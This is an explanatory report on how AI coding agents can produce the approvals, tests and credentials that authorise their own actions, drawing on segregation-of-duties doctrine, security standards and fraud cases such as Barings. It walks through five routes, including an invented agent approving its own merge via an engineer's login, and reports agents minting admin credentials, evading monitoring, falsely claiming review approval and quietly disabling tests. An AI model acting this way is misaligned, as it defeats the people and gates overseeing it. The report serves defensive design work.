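# Keeping AI agents from producing the approvals, tests and credentials that authorise their own actions

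## How an agent can come to authorise its own actions

Self-authorisation is a control weakness in which a party that needs permission to act can also make, alter or obtain whatever counts as permission. Bookkeepers have long guarded against it by ensuring that whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. The general rule, segregation of duties (also called separation of duties), is that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. An AI agent working through a long task must pass many checkpoints, where a test must succeed or a reviewer must approve, and it often has the means to satisfy them without anyone else's help. Whether segregation of duties works for agents, and with what drawbacks, depends first on how agents work and what the checkpoints examine.

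### Agents, tools and subagents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by reading and editing files, running commands or searching the web. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, verifies the result and starts again, using each result to decide what to do next. An agent asked to fix failing tests will run them, read the errors, search for the relevant code, edit it and run the tests again. Agents therefore check their own work routinely, which is fine until somebody else's system accepts the agent's check as proof.

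*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as everything it can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. For Claude Code on a developer's machine, this includes any command the developer could type, though the developer can require the agent to ask before running one. If the machine holds a login to the company's code repository, the agent can usually use that login too.

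An agent can also start other agents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally begins with a fresh context, without the conversation so far, and works from a message in which the parent agent summarises the task. By default, it runs on its parent's model and inherits its parent's permission mode. It can start subagents of its own, by default up to three layers down. An instance is a running copy of a model with its own context and task.

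An access system grants permissions and attributes actions to principals, which can be people or agents. Separate instances of an agent may not be separate principals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts a report, hands the draft to another agent for review and then sends the approved version outside the organisation. The reviewing agent in that example is a separate principal with its own identity and credentials, but a subagent that works through its parent's login would not be.

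### What a gate checks

A gate is a point in a workflow where an action cannot go ahead until a stated condition is met. The simplest gate for an agent is a permission prompt, where the agent proposes a command and waits for the user to approve it. Some products now give that decision to a second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a separate agent, rather than the user, approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. The sandbox is the restricted area where the agent may work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7.

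Much of the evidence about agents and gates comes from software development. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, each pull request has the discussion, the changed lines and the test results in one place, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

A required check is an automated test run that must succeed before anyone can merge a change. However, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check that the system skipped also satisfies the rule.

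A protected branch is a line of development, usually the main one, for which an administrator has set rules, such as requiring two approving reviews and a passing test run. By default, these rules do not apply to people with administrator permissions.

A gating artifact is what a gate checks before it allows an action. Its producer is anyone who creates it or can alter it, and its consumer is the party whose action it allows. Self-authorisation occurs when the producer and consumer are the same party, or when one party directs both. Someone who did not write a test but could have edited it before it ran is therefore a producer of its result.

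Four kinds of gating artifact come up again and again.

A credential is a password, key or token that should prove that someone with authority gave access to whoever presents it. It directly shows only that the presenter has it. Whether the presenter was the one given access has to be inferred from how carefully people issue and store credentials.

A passing test is evidence only of the behaviour that the test exercises, as Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding*, an analysis of security in systems that nobody fully understands. Someone has to judge from outside the test whether that behaviour is the right one.

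An approval should prove that a second party with the authority to refuse looked at the action and accepted it. It is also valuable because the approver can be held accountable later. Dykstra observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. Approvals no longer always come from people. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let the platform's AI reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number, though the setting is off by default.

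Cited evidence is a document, log or other source that an agent cites to justify an action, such as a refund policy that permits the refund it is about to pay. It should prove that the grounds for the action exist independently of the agent. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for document stores that agents consult, has a governed mode in which the author of a document version cannot also publish it to the store, even if the author holds a reviewer's rank. In the ungoverned mode, one author can write and publish in a single step, so an agent may later cite a document it wrote itself.

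### A billing bug, step by step

In an invented example, a subscription company charges customers for the whole month even if they cancel partway through. An engineer, Dana, asks an agent to change this so that customers pay only for the days they used. Merging into the main branch requires a passing check and one approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. The agent has its own account for opening pull requests, but Dana's account is also logged in on the machine where the agent runs.

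The agent rewrites the billing function to divide the monthly price by 30 and multiply the result by the number of days used. It then writes a test in which a customer on a $310 plan cancels after ten days and owes $103.33. The test passes on the company's server. The merge still needs an approval, so the agent submits one through Dana's account and merges the change.

| Step | Producer | Consumer | What the record holds |
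|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | None: the fix is the thing the gate holds back | None yet | A proposed change from the agent's account |
| Write the test | The agent | The agent, whose merge depends on the result | A new test in the same pull request |
| Run the test | The agent, since it wrote what the server ran | The agent | A passing required check, with a time and a revision |
| Approve | The agent, through Dana's account | The agent | An approval by Dana, who is not the author |
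| Merge | None: the merge uses the artifacts already there | The agent | A merge that met every rule |

The last column is accurate about accounts and test runs, but an auditor who reads it will conclude that two parties took part and that one examined the other's work. In fact, the agent produced the artifacts that opened both the test gate and the approval gate, which were there to restrain it.

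Small changes would have given the gates something to check. Another engineer could have written the test from the customer contract, before or after the fix, or Dana could have kept the approving login somewhere the agent could not reach. Either change would have removed the test or the login from the agent's control without changing who did the rest of the work.

### Five routes

There are at least five ways an agent can come to control the approval, test or credential that authorises its own actions, and they need different defences. The billing agent used two of them.

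1. The agent makes the artifact. The billing test is a mild case of this. A starker one concerns credentials: during internal testing at OpenAI, a model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and created a fresh administrator credential with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Test results can be open to the same thing. On GitHub anyone with write permission can set the state of a check, unless an administrator specifies the one application from which the gate will accept it.

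2. The agent alters the artifact, or the thing it vouches for, after somebody issued it. A reviewer approves one version and a different version runs. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reports building a gate that at first verified only the description of an approved action, so that a swap between approval and execution went through. The later design ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and makes it valid for one use. GitHub can dismiss an approval when new commits change what the reviewer saw, but on a protected branch an administrator has to switch that option on.

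3. The agent acts under someone else's identity. The platform records an account, and readers of the record take the account for a person. This is how the billing agent got its approval, and Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found the same thing in a startup's merge records.

4. The agent changes the gate's settings. Here it needs no artifact at all, because it supplies the condition under which the gate opens. Auditors call this override: getting past a control by using authority over the control itself. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which presents a platform for scientific computing, gives a small and concrete defence. Its agents may edit files in the user's project without asking, but any write elsewhere in the home directory needs the user's yes, since such a write could reach the agent's own configuration and change its permissions.

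5. The agent asks an agent that it has started to approve. Two instances take part and one of them directs the other, which is why the definition of self-authorisation covers direction as well as identity. An industry analysis that Jing quotes observes that people cannot approve their own requests, while agents can, "by routing through each other."

The fifth route is the hardest to judge from outside, because asking another agent for a review is often good practice. The judgement depends on who chose the reviewer, who wrote its instructions and what its answer can authorise. In the Codex mode that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the product puts the reviewer at the sandbox boundary. A subagent, by contrast, learns about the work from a brief that the requesting agent wrote. If the brief describes the billing fix as a routine correction with full test coverage, the subagent starts from that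 description, though it can still open the files and disagree.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code addresses part of this problem by putting a header on each subagent's report to its parent, stating that any claim of approval inside carries no authority from the user. The label helps the parent read the report correctly, but it doesn't affect a later gate that counts approvals without checking their source. The checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses the underlying permissions. It covers whether a reviewer can read what authority a subagent holds, whether that authority is narrower than its parent's, and whether any operation depends on the model being truthful about its own intent. A subagent without permission to approve merges cannot open the merge gate, even if its parent asks it to.

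### Why it needs no bad intent

The billing agent divided the monthly price by 30 to get a daily rate. Suppose the company's contracts say that customers pay for the share of the actual month they used. A customer who cancels on 10 March then owes 10/31 of the $310 monthly price, or $100, but the new code charges $103.33. The test does not catch the error because the agent worked out the expected answer from the same misunderstanding, so that answer is also $103.33. Rerunning the test would not help, and adding more of the agent's own tests might not either, if they all divide by 30.

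No one in this story tried to deceive anyone. The agent was careful by its own standards, since it wrote a test it could have skipped. Dykstra places the greatest risk where the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. That risk comes from the arrangement, so it applies equally to honest and dishonest agents. An agent that patches, tests and certifies its own work is self-attesting, however polished the result looks.

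Even the use of Dana's account could have an innocent explanation. Dana asked for a fix, and the agent found that the fix needed an approval before it could be merged into the main branch. The agent may have treated the missing approval like a missing file, as one more thing to supply to complete the task. Agents do stretch instructions in this way. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, told not to send Slack messages, had interpreted the instruction so broadly that it interfered with the monitoring of agent behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

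Some cases are less innocent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and of misrepresenting success in around 2%. Some of these agents merged pull requests without authorisation or falsely claimed that review agents had approved. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

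The difference in motive has only a limited effect on how a gate should be designed, because an agent that cannot reach Dana's login cannot approve through it, whether it is trying to deceive or just to finish the task. Mistakes are harder to keep out. A second party stops the 30-day error only if it does not make the same error, and another instance of the same model may well make it.

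## What segregation-of-duties doctrine requires

### Four duties in one payment

Accountants divide the handling of a transaction into four duties: authorising it, holding the asset, recording what happened, and reconciling the records with an outside source such as a bank statement. Under segregation of duties, each should belong to a different person.

If a company owes a supplier $8,000 for office chairs, a manager authorises the payment, a cashier with control of the bank account sends it, and a bookkeeper records it in the ledger. At the end of the month, a fourth employee compares the ledger with the bank statement. If the cashier sends another $8,000 to a private account, the fourth employee will see a withdrawal that isn't in the ledger and ask about it. A cashier who also kept the ledger could record the theft as a second order of chairs, and one who also did the monthly comparison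 could mark the withdrawal as matched.

Segregation of duties is meant to stop a person who can take money from hiding the loss without help. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of purchase orders. If different people must create and approve them, a fraud needs at least two conspirators, which makes exposure considerably more likely. This does not end fraud, because people do find accomplices, and the losses can be large.

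Separation of duties also helps keep records accurate. A computer can check that a ledger adds up, but not whether the goods it lists arrived. Nash and Poland's 1990 paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, explains that companies deal with this by splitting an operation into parts, giving each part to a different person, and relying on the parts to agree. For example, one employee records a supplier's invoice, another confirms that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and a third authorises payment. An approval gate for an agent also relies on agreement between separate parties, since no code-hosting platform can tell whether a billing function matches a customer's contract.

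### Two keys and a certifier

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for secure systems. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock with two keys is sturdier than a lock with one, because different parties can keep the keys and no single mistake or betrayal can then open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

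Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs, people or organisations to hold the keys, so their principle doesn't rule out an AI reviewer. They also meant the principle to protect against accidents, which matters for agents that make unintentional mistakes.

Permissions have layers. Determining whether a user could read a file means checking whether the user has access, whether they can change the list of people with access, whether they can change who controls that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot approve a merge but can edit the list of approvers could add itself to that list.

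David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney gave the closest classical statement of the split between producer and consumer in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security mostly protected secrets, whereas businesses mostly need accurate records. Researchers held a workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

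In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only by running procedures, such as "post a payment". Somebody must first certify that each procedure leaves the data in a valid state. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Without that rule, a dishonest programmer could certify a payment procedure that skims a little off every invoice and then run it. The certification is a gating artifact, which the certifier produces and the user who runs the procedure consumes.

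Similarly, a coding agent might write a deployment script, add it to the list of commands that may run without the user's permission, and run it. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, the party that certified the script by adding it to the list could not also run it. To enforce this, the gate would need a record of who added the script. Simon and Zurko point out that the 1987 model did not include the certifier's identity, so security administrators had to remember it and enforce the rule themselves. A list that contains only the allowed commands also lacks this information.

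### Which version of the rule stops an agent

Clark and Wilson's paper suggested that each user should be allowed to run only a fixed set of programs. Under this static separation, if clerks enter invoices and supervisors authorise payments, nobody is ever both a clerk and a supervisor.

Nash and Poland objected that offices do not work like that. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help the clerks with a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may check a complicated one, but officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Nash and Poland therefore proposed an object-based rule, under which users may carry out a transaction on an item only if they are authorised for that kind of transaction and have carried out no other transaction on that item.

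Nash and Poland also worried that people would work around rules that are too strict. At lunchtime, the only person in the office who can perform the next step may already have performed an earlier one. If the system refuses, staff will borrow each other's passwords, much as the billing agent used Dana's account to approve its own change. Nash and Poland proposed letting a second employee redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature and signing again.

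To enforce an object-based rule, a system has to remember who did what to each item. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed a way to do this, and *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) illustrates it with a cheque. Each cheque voucher carries a list of the steps it must go through and the role that may perform each one. When someone completes a step, their name replaces the role on the list. Once Tom, a clerk, has prepared the voucher and Dick, a supervisor, has approved it, another clerk called Harry can issue the cheque. Tom cannot issue it because he prepared the voucher, although he is also a clerk and may issue cheques on other vouchers.

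This works because a voucher is short-lived and accumulates little history. The account behind it may last for decades, but it changes only through actions on vouchers, so the system needs to store very little history. Pull requests relate to a repository's main branch in the same way. If every change to the branch goes through a pull request, a gate can apply the rule using only the names on that pull request.

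Simon and Zurko later classified the variants and added their own, history-based separation. The differences matter when an agent uses an approval it gave earlier in the same task. Suppose the billing agent's own account has as many permissions as the rule in force allows. Dana requests the fix. The agent writes it, approves it at 10:00 and tries to merge it at 10:20 using that approval.

| Variant | Rule | What happens to the agent |
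|---|---|---|
| Static | No one may ever belong to both the approver role and the merger role | Stopped: an account that can merge could not have approved anything |
| Simple dynamic | One account may have both roles but may not use them at the same time | Not stopped: it leaves the approver role at 10:01 and takes up the merger role at 10:20 |
| Object-based | No one may act on an item they have already acted on | Stopped at 10:00, because it wrote the change it is trying to approve |
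| Operational | One person's roles may not together cover every action in a task | Stopped if the task consists of writing, approving and merging; not stopped if Dana's request counts as an action too |
| History-based | No one may perform every action in a task on the same item | Stopped at 10:20 if the task consists of writing, approving and merging; not stopped if Dana's request counts as an action too |

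The last two rows show a mistake that is easy to make when writing a policy for agents. A person nearly always makes the request. If the policy counts the request as one of the steps, the involvement of two parties satisfies the rule even though only the agent has looked at the code. A safer policy specifies which two steps different parties must perform, so that whoever issues an approval may not use it to merge. Simon and Zurko's history controls can express this rule because they record which principal performed which action on which target.

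Object-based separation is safer by default but blocks too much. If a reviewer asks for a correction, the agent cannot make it, because that would be a second action on the same pull request. The rule also depends on where one item ends and the next begins, so an agent could get around it by copying its code into a new pull request with a clean history. Sandhu noticed a similar problem with accounts. If Dick created an account, he should not approve cheques drawn on it, even though the cheque and the account are separate items.

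The term "dynamic" is also ambiguous. Sandhu uses it for a rule that would stop the agent, while Simon and Zurko use it for a family of rules that includes one that would not. A buyer therefore has to ask which kind of dynamic separation of duties a product has.

### What the doctrine assumes about people

These rules assume that the people they separate have distinct identities and different interests, fear punishment, and take a risk when they recruit an accomplice. Agent instances meet none of these conditions unless somebody arranges it, and nobody can make an instance fear punishment.

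Identity is the easiest requirement to meet, since an administrator can give every agent its own account and keys. But Simon and Zurko held that duties must be separate between users, and one user may have several principals. They wanted systems to group all of a user's principals before applying a rule. For agents, the equivalent group would be a parent and every subagent it directs, so ten subagents with separate accounts would count as one party.

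Nash and Poland describe the same difficulty with people. The RGL250, a hand-held device that financial institutions used to authorise payment messages, separated the roles of manager and authorising officer, but its manufacturer suggested that a small branch could give one manager two identities. Nash and Poland supposed that security authorities accepted this because nobody in a small branch could conceal an improper switch of roles. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that switches accounts, because it has no colleagues nearby to notice.

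Differing interests are harder to arrange. A supervisor who approves a clerk's false voucher gains nothing from the theft and may lose their job over it. Sandhu observes that paper systems depended on employees who would refuse to process an improper voucher. Two agent instances have no separate pay or careers, and their closest equivalent to an interest is the goal in their instructions. A reviewing instance instructed to help get the billing fix merged has the same goal as the instance that wrote it. It can be instructed to look for reasons to refuse instead, but whether two instances of the same model would then judge differently is an empirical question.

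Nobody can dismiss, fine or prosecute an instance, but the RGL250 offers a precedent for this too. Clerks entered the payment details without logging in. Two officers from separate teams then had to authorise each payment, and the organisation held them personally accountable, including for the clerk's accuracy. The doctrine has therefore long allowed a worker to bear no formal responsibility, provided that the worker never authorises anything. An agent could do the clerk's job on those terms.

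People and agents differ most in how easily they can recruit an accomplice. A dishonest clerk who approaches a supervisor about colluding risks immediate exposure. Clark and Wilson suggested making collusion riskier still by choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators would work on the same transaction only by chance. An agent can start a reviewer, write its instructions and, if it refuses, start another. Unless the system logs the refusals and someone acts on them, the agent risks nothing by trying again. Random selection would help little if all the candidates were copies of one model working from the same instructions.

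*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring who can do what in an agent system, distinguishes replicating authority from separating it. If a parent agent that can delete a database alone starts a subagent that can also delete it alone, the parent has only replicated its authority, because either agent can still do the damage. Authority would be separated only if deleting the database required both agents.

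Sandhu wanted preparing, approving and issuing a cheque to be three separate procedures even when programs make the decisions, with no programmer able to modify all three. The separation would then apply to the people who write and install the procedures, because the procedures themselves run automatically. This was a response to others, who had argued that a single program might as well do all three steps, provided that its programmer does not use it in production.

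This seems the most natural way to extend the doctrine to agents, because fear can deter the person who wrote a program but not the program itself. For an AI reviewer, the programmer's role belongs to whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions and sets its permissions, so an agent that writes its own reviewer's instructions has taken over part of that role. Sandhu's rule needs tightening, because as stated it allows one programmer to modify two of the three procedures, and control over preparing and approving is enough for self-authorisation.

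### What current standards ask

Most of the standards that auditors apply today assume that people hold the duties. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. Under AC-5, an organisation must decide and document which duties of individuals need separating, then define access permissions to support this. In its accompanying discussion, NIST explains that separation reduces the risk of abuse without collusion, and adds that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit function. AC-5 does not specifically address AI agents, so an organisation could include them in its list but is not required to.

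SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants under which auditors report on a service company's controls. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, design, develop, test, approve and implement changes to its software and systems to meet its objectives. Segregation of duties appears in a separate criterion on access, CC6.3. CC8.1 does not require different parties to perform its steps, and it does not mention agents. A company whose agent tests and approves its own changes can therefore produce a record for every step, and the auditor has to decide whether the approvals count.

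SLSA, a framework of security levels for software supply chains, is more exact. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a track for source code (SLSA, 2025). At Level 4, the track's highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Their approval must cover the final revision, so nobody can get approval for one version and merge another, and it is valid only for a particular context, such as one branch of one repository.

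Under SLSA's definition, a trusted person must be human, so if an agent uploads a change from its own account, two humans must review it. The billing company's single approval would not have been enough even if Dana had really given it. But if the agent uploads through Dana's account, the record shows a trusted person as the uploader, and one more reviewer is enough. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to hide the agent behind an employee's login.

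SLSA also lets an organisation grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot". Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project uses. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and codebase that no one can influence unilaterally. The requirements do not mention AI agents, and it is unclear how the test applies to them. Even if an agent's code is fixed, its behaviour may depend on a prompt or file that one person can edit. Such an agent should fail the test, given the test's evident purpose.

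Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone using the system acts on it. Such a system might, for example, match faces from a camera against a database. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the verifiers must be natural persons, a second model could not replace either of them. The article does not address agents that approve their own work, and it would not cover a coding agent like the one in the billing example.

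Of the five, only the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) addresses agents directly. It is a catalogue of 191 testable requirements published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and has a chapter on agents and the software that coordinates them. Under control C9.5.3 of version 1.0, application logic, never the model, must make access decisions. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a practitioner's guide that numbers the control 9.6.4, treats both this rule and human approval for high-impact actions as non-negotiable. OWASP's *付録 D*, a Japanese edition of the standard's control inventory, also lists a unique cryptographic identity for agents.

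C9.5.3 would have stopped the billing agent from treating its own belief that Dana would approve as an approval, but not from using Dana's login. The application logic would have checked the account, found that Dana had permission to approve, and allowed the merge. Keeping the model out of the access decision therefore does not prevent an agent from producing the approval it relies on.

### Whether a model may act as reviewer

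A rule like C9.5.3 exists because a language model produces plausible text, whereas an access decision has to be authoritative and consistent. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) adds that once the boundary between the model and the authorisation system blurs, no amount of careful prompting makes up for the lost control. For example, if a request includes the sentence "the user has already agreed to this", a model may accept it as true, but a permission table has no way to read it.

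A permission table can establish that an agent may delete files in a certain folder, but not that one of those files is the only copy of the customer list. A human reviewer could notice, but a person who had to answer all the requests that go to Codex's reviewing agent would probably stop reading them. People can also be persuaded. OWASP (2025), in its list of the top risks for agentic applications, describes polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

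For many actions, the realistic alternative to a model reviewer is no reviewer. Chen and colleagues count the model reviewers in Codex and in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, as additional parties that must take part in an action. Their count does not measure how well the reviewers judge, so it would include one that approved everything.

How far this conflicts with C9.5.3 depends on whether the model's approval can replace the user's. In Gemini CLI, the model's review is added to any confirmation the user must give, so the model can block an action but cannot consent for the user. In Codex's automatic mode, the model's approval replaces the user's. That looks like a model making an access decision, which C9.5.3 forbids on a plain reading.

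The control forbids very little if application logic counts as in charge whenever ordinary code decides which requests reach the reviewer and enforces the answer, because a developer can write almost any gate to wait for a model's approval. OpenAI could use this reading to defend Codex's reviewing agent, and GitHub could use it to defend the setting that lets its AI reviewer's approvals count toward a merge. The control has more force under a stricter reading, in which a model may block actions that the rules allow but may never override a refusal. This would slow down a product like Codex, because every action that the reviewing agent now approves would have to wait for a person.

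## What fraud records and experiments with people show

If segregation of duties works, a thief who needs an accomplice should steal less often or get caught sooner. Nobody can test this directly on real companies, so the evidence comes from frauds that investigators solved, control failures that companies disclosed, and experiments in which two people decide together.

### 2,402 investigated frauds

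The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveyed its certified examiners for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). It asked them to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024 in which someone defrauded their own employer. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The cases came from 143 countries and territories, with 43% from the United States and Canada.

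The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. A few very large cases raised the average loss to $1,457,000.

Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and some did both. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. People who defraud their employers therefore often produce the evidence that a checker will later read.

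Losses rose steeply with the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses | Median duration | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

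ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get past controls together. The median duration is the same in every row, although that explanation might lead one to expect groups' frauds to stay hidden for longer. Groups took more each month. The amounts taken by groups and lone fraudsters also overlap a good deal. A quarter of lone fraudsters took $250,000 or more, and a quarter of the largest groups took $65,000 or less.

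Accomplices often came from outside the company. Vendors took part in 29% of cases, with a median loss of $240,000, and customers in 11%, with a median loss of $372,000. The median loss was lower, at $200,000, when the accomplices were other employees. Dividing duties among staff does little to stop a supplier who sends false invoices and shares the proceeds with the person who approves them.

ACFE also asked examiners for the main control weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Override was about equally common in frauds by ordinary employees, managers and owners, at 19% or 20% for each. This is surprising because senior people have more authority to misuse, and it suggests that junior staff often have more power over controls than their job titles imply.

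ACFE compares losses for 18 controls, but segregation of duties is not one of them, so the study provides no direct estimate of its effect. The comparisons still help in judging how far to trust such data.

| Control | Share of cases with it | Median loss with / without | Median months with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 |
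| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 |
| Job rotation or mandatory holiday | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | 51% | $80,000 / $150,000 | 10 / 15 |
| Fraud training for managers | 66% | $84,000 / $150,000 | 11 / 16 |
| Fraud training for employees | 67% | $85,000 / $141,000 | 12 / 15 |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 12 |
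| External audit of accounts | 83% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 15 |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 18 |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 |
| External audit of financial controls | 72% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 16 |
| Management certification of accounts | 76% | $100,000 / $148,000 | 12 / 18 |
| Anti-fraud policy | 65% | $90,000 / $126,000 | 12 / 15 |
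| Independent audit committee | 69% | $100,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 15 |
| Dedicated fraud team | 54% | $100,000 / $125,000 | 11 / 15 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 |

Job rotation and mandatory holidays come closest to segregation of duties, because they temporarily put a second person in charge of the first one's records. Organisations with this control lost about half as much to fraud as those without it.

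### What the fraud cases cannot show

Codes of conduct are associated with the same 50% reduction in losses as surprise audits. A code is only a document, so it is unlikely to reduce losses as much as the audits do. More likely, companies that write one are also better run in other ways, and this kind of confounding affects every row of the table.

Company size does not explain much of the gap between $84,000 and $186,000. Only 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had management review, against 79% of larger ones. But the median loss was $126,000 in the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 in the rest, a difference too small to produce that gap. Either the reviews reduce losses or the companies differ in some other way that affects the size of the loss.

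A deeper problem is that the study includes only frauds that were committed and discovered. If segregation of duties deters a cashier from stealing, there is no case to report. Measuring that benefit would require comparing fraud rates at similar companies with and without the control, but ACFE has no count of companies without fraud. Asking each examiner for their largest case also biases the sample towards large losses.

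This also makes it unclear why 49% of cases involved several perpetrators. Accomplices may be easy to find, in which case requiring a second person achieves little. Or segregation of duties may stop most lone thieves, so that the remaining frauds are mostly committed by groups.

A larger theft may need more people, so the sixfold gap between $55,000 and $324,000 does not show that adding people makes a fraud larger. A clerk acting alone can steal from petty cash, but getting a company to pay $2 million for machinery that never arrives may take a buyer, a supplier and someone to sign for the delivery. The type of fraud also affects how many people are involved, because bribery needs one person to pay the bribe and another to accept it.

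### Weaknesses that companies must disclose

Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids one of these problems because it does not start from known frauds. The 2002 law requires companies listed in the United States to report material weaknesses in their financial controls, which are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed.

Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied 261 companies that had disclosed a material weakness in their internal control. A lack of segregation of duties was among the common problems. Companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex, and Ge and McVay concluded that poor control usually went with too few resources for accounting. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of Weaknesses in Internal Control over Financial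 Reporting*, found much the same in 779 companies, which were also often young, growing fast or restructuring. A company with three people in its finance department may not have enough staff to divide the work.

In *Accruals Quality and Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2007), the same three researchers also examined the accounts of 705 companies with material weaknesses. Accruals are amounts that a company records before the cash moves, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. At companies with weak controls, accruals matched later cash flows less well, which is a sign of deliberate or accidental misstatement. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses and was not evident for weaknesses confined to particular accounts.

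This is better evidence than ACFE's that weak controls and unreliable records go together, but it covers material weaknesses in general, not just missing segregation of duties. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Auditors often discover a weakness by tracing an error they have found, so bad accounts can lead to a disclosed weakness as well as result from one. Individual cases show more clearly how a missing or defeated separation allows fraud.

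### Barings

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, part of a British merchant bank, in 1992. He was supposed to make low-risk profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he placed large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds and hid the losses. He could do this because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades.

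Presenting the official inquiry's findings to Parliament in July 1995, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, said that the hidden losses at Barings had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

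At Barings, Leeson produced his own settlement records. London sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests or reconciling them with known trades, so his figures were enough to release the funds for his next bets. The Independent reported that at the end of each month he apparently used accounting entries to shrink the balance of a secret account, numbered 88888, and reversed them a day or more later. Anyone who looked only at month-end balances would have seen a small and plausible number.

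Leeson also produced evidence for the auditors. According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, they found a discrepancy of 7.7 billion yen (about $82 million) in January 1995, and he eventually explained it as money owed by the trading firm Spear Leeds & Kellogg. The Independent reports that he falsified a confirmation of the debt, then manufactured evidence that the firm had paid it.

Other people worked in the back office, but they worked for Leeson, who had told them to shred one copy of the statements for account 88888. Counting the employees would have suggested a separation of duties that did not exist. An agent that starts a subagent to keep its records is in much the same position as Leeson was with his clerks.

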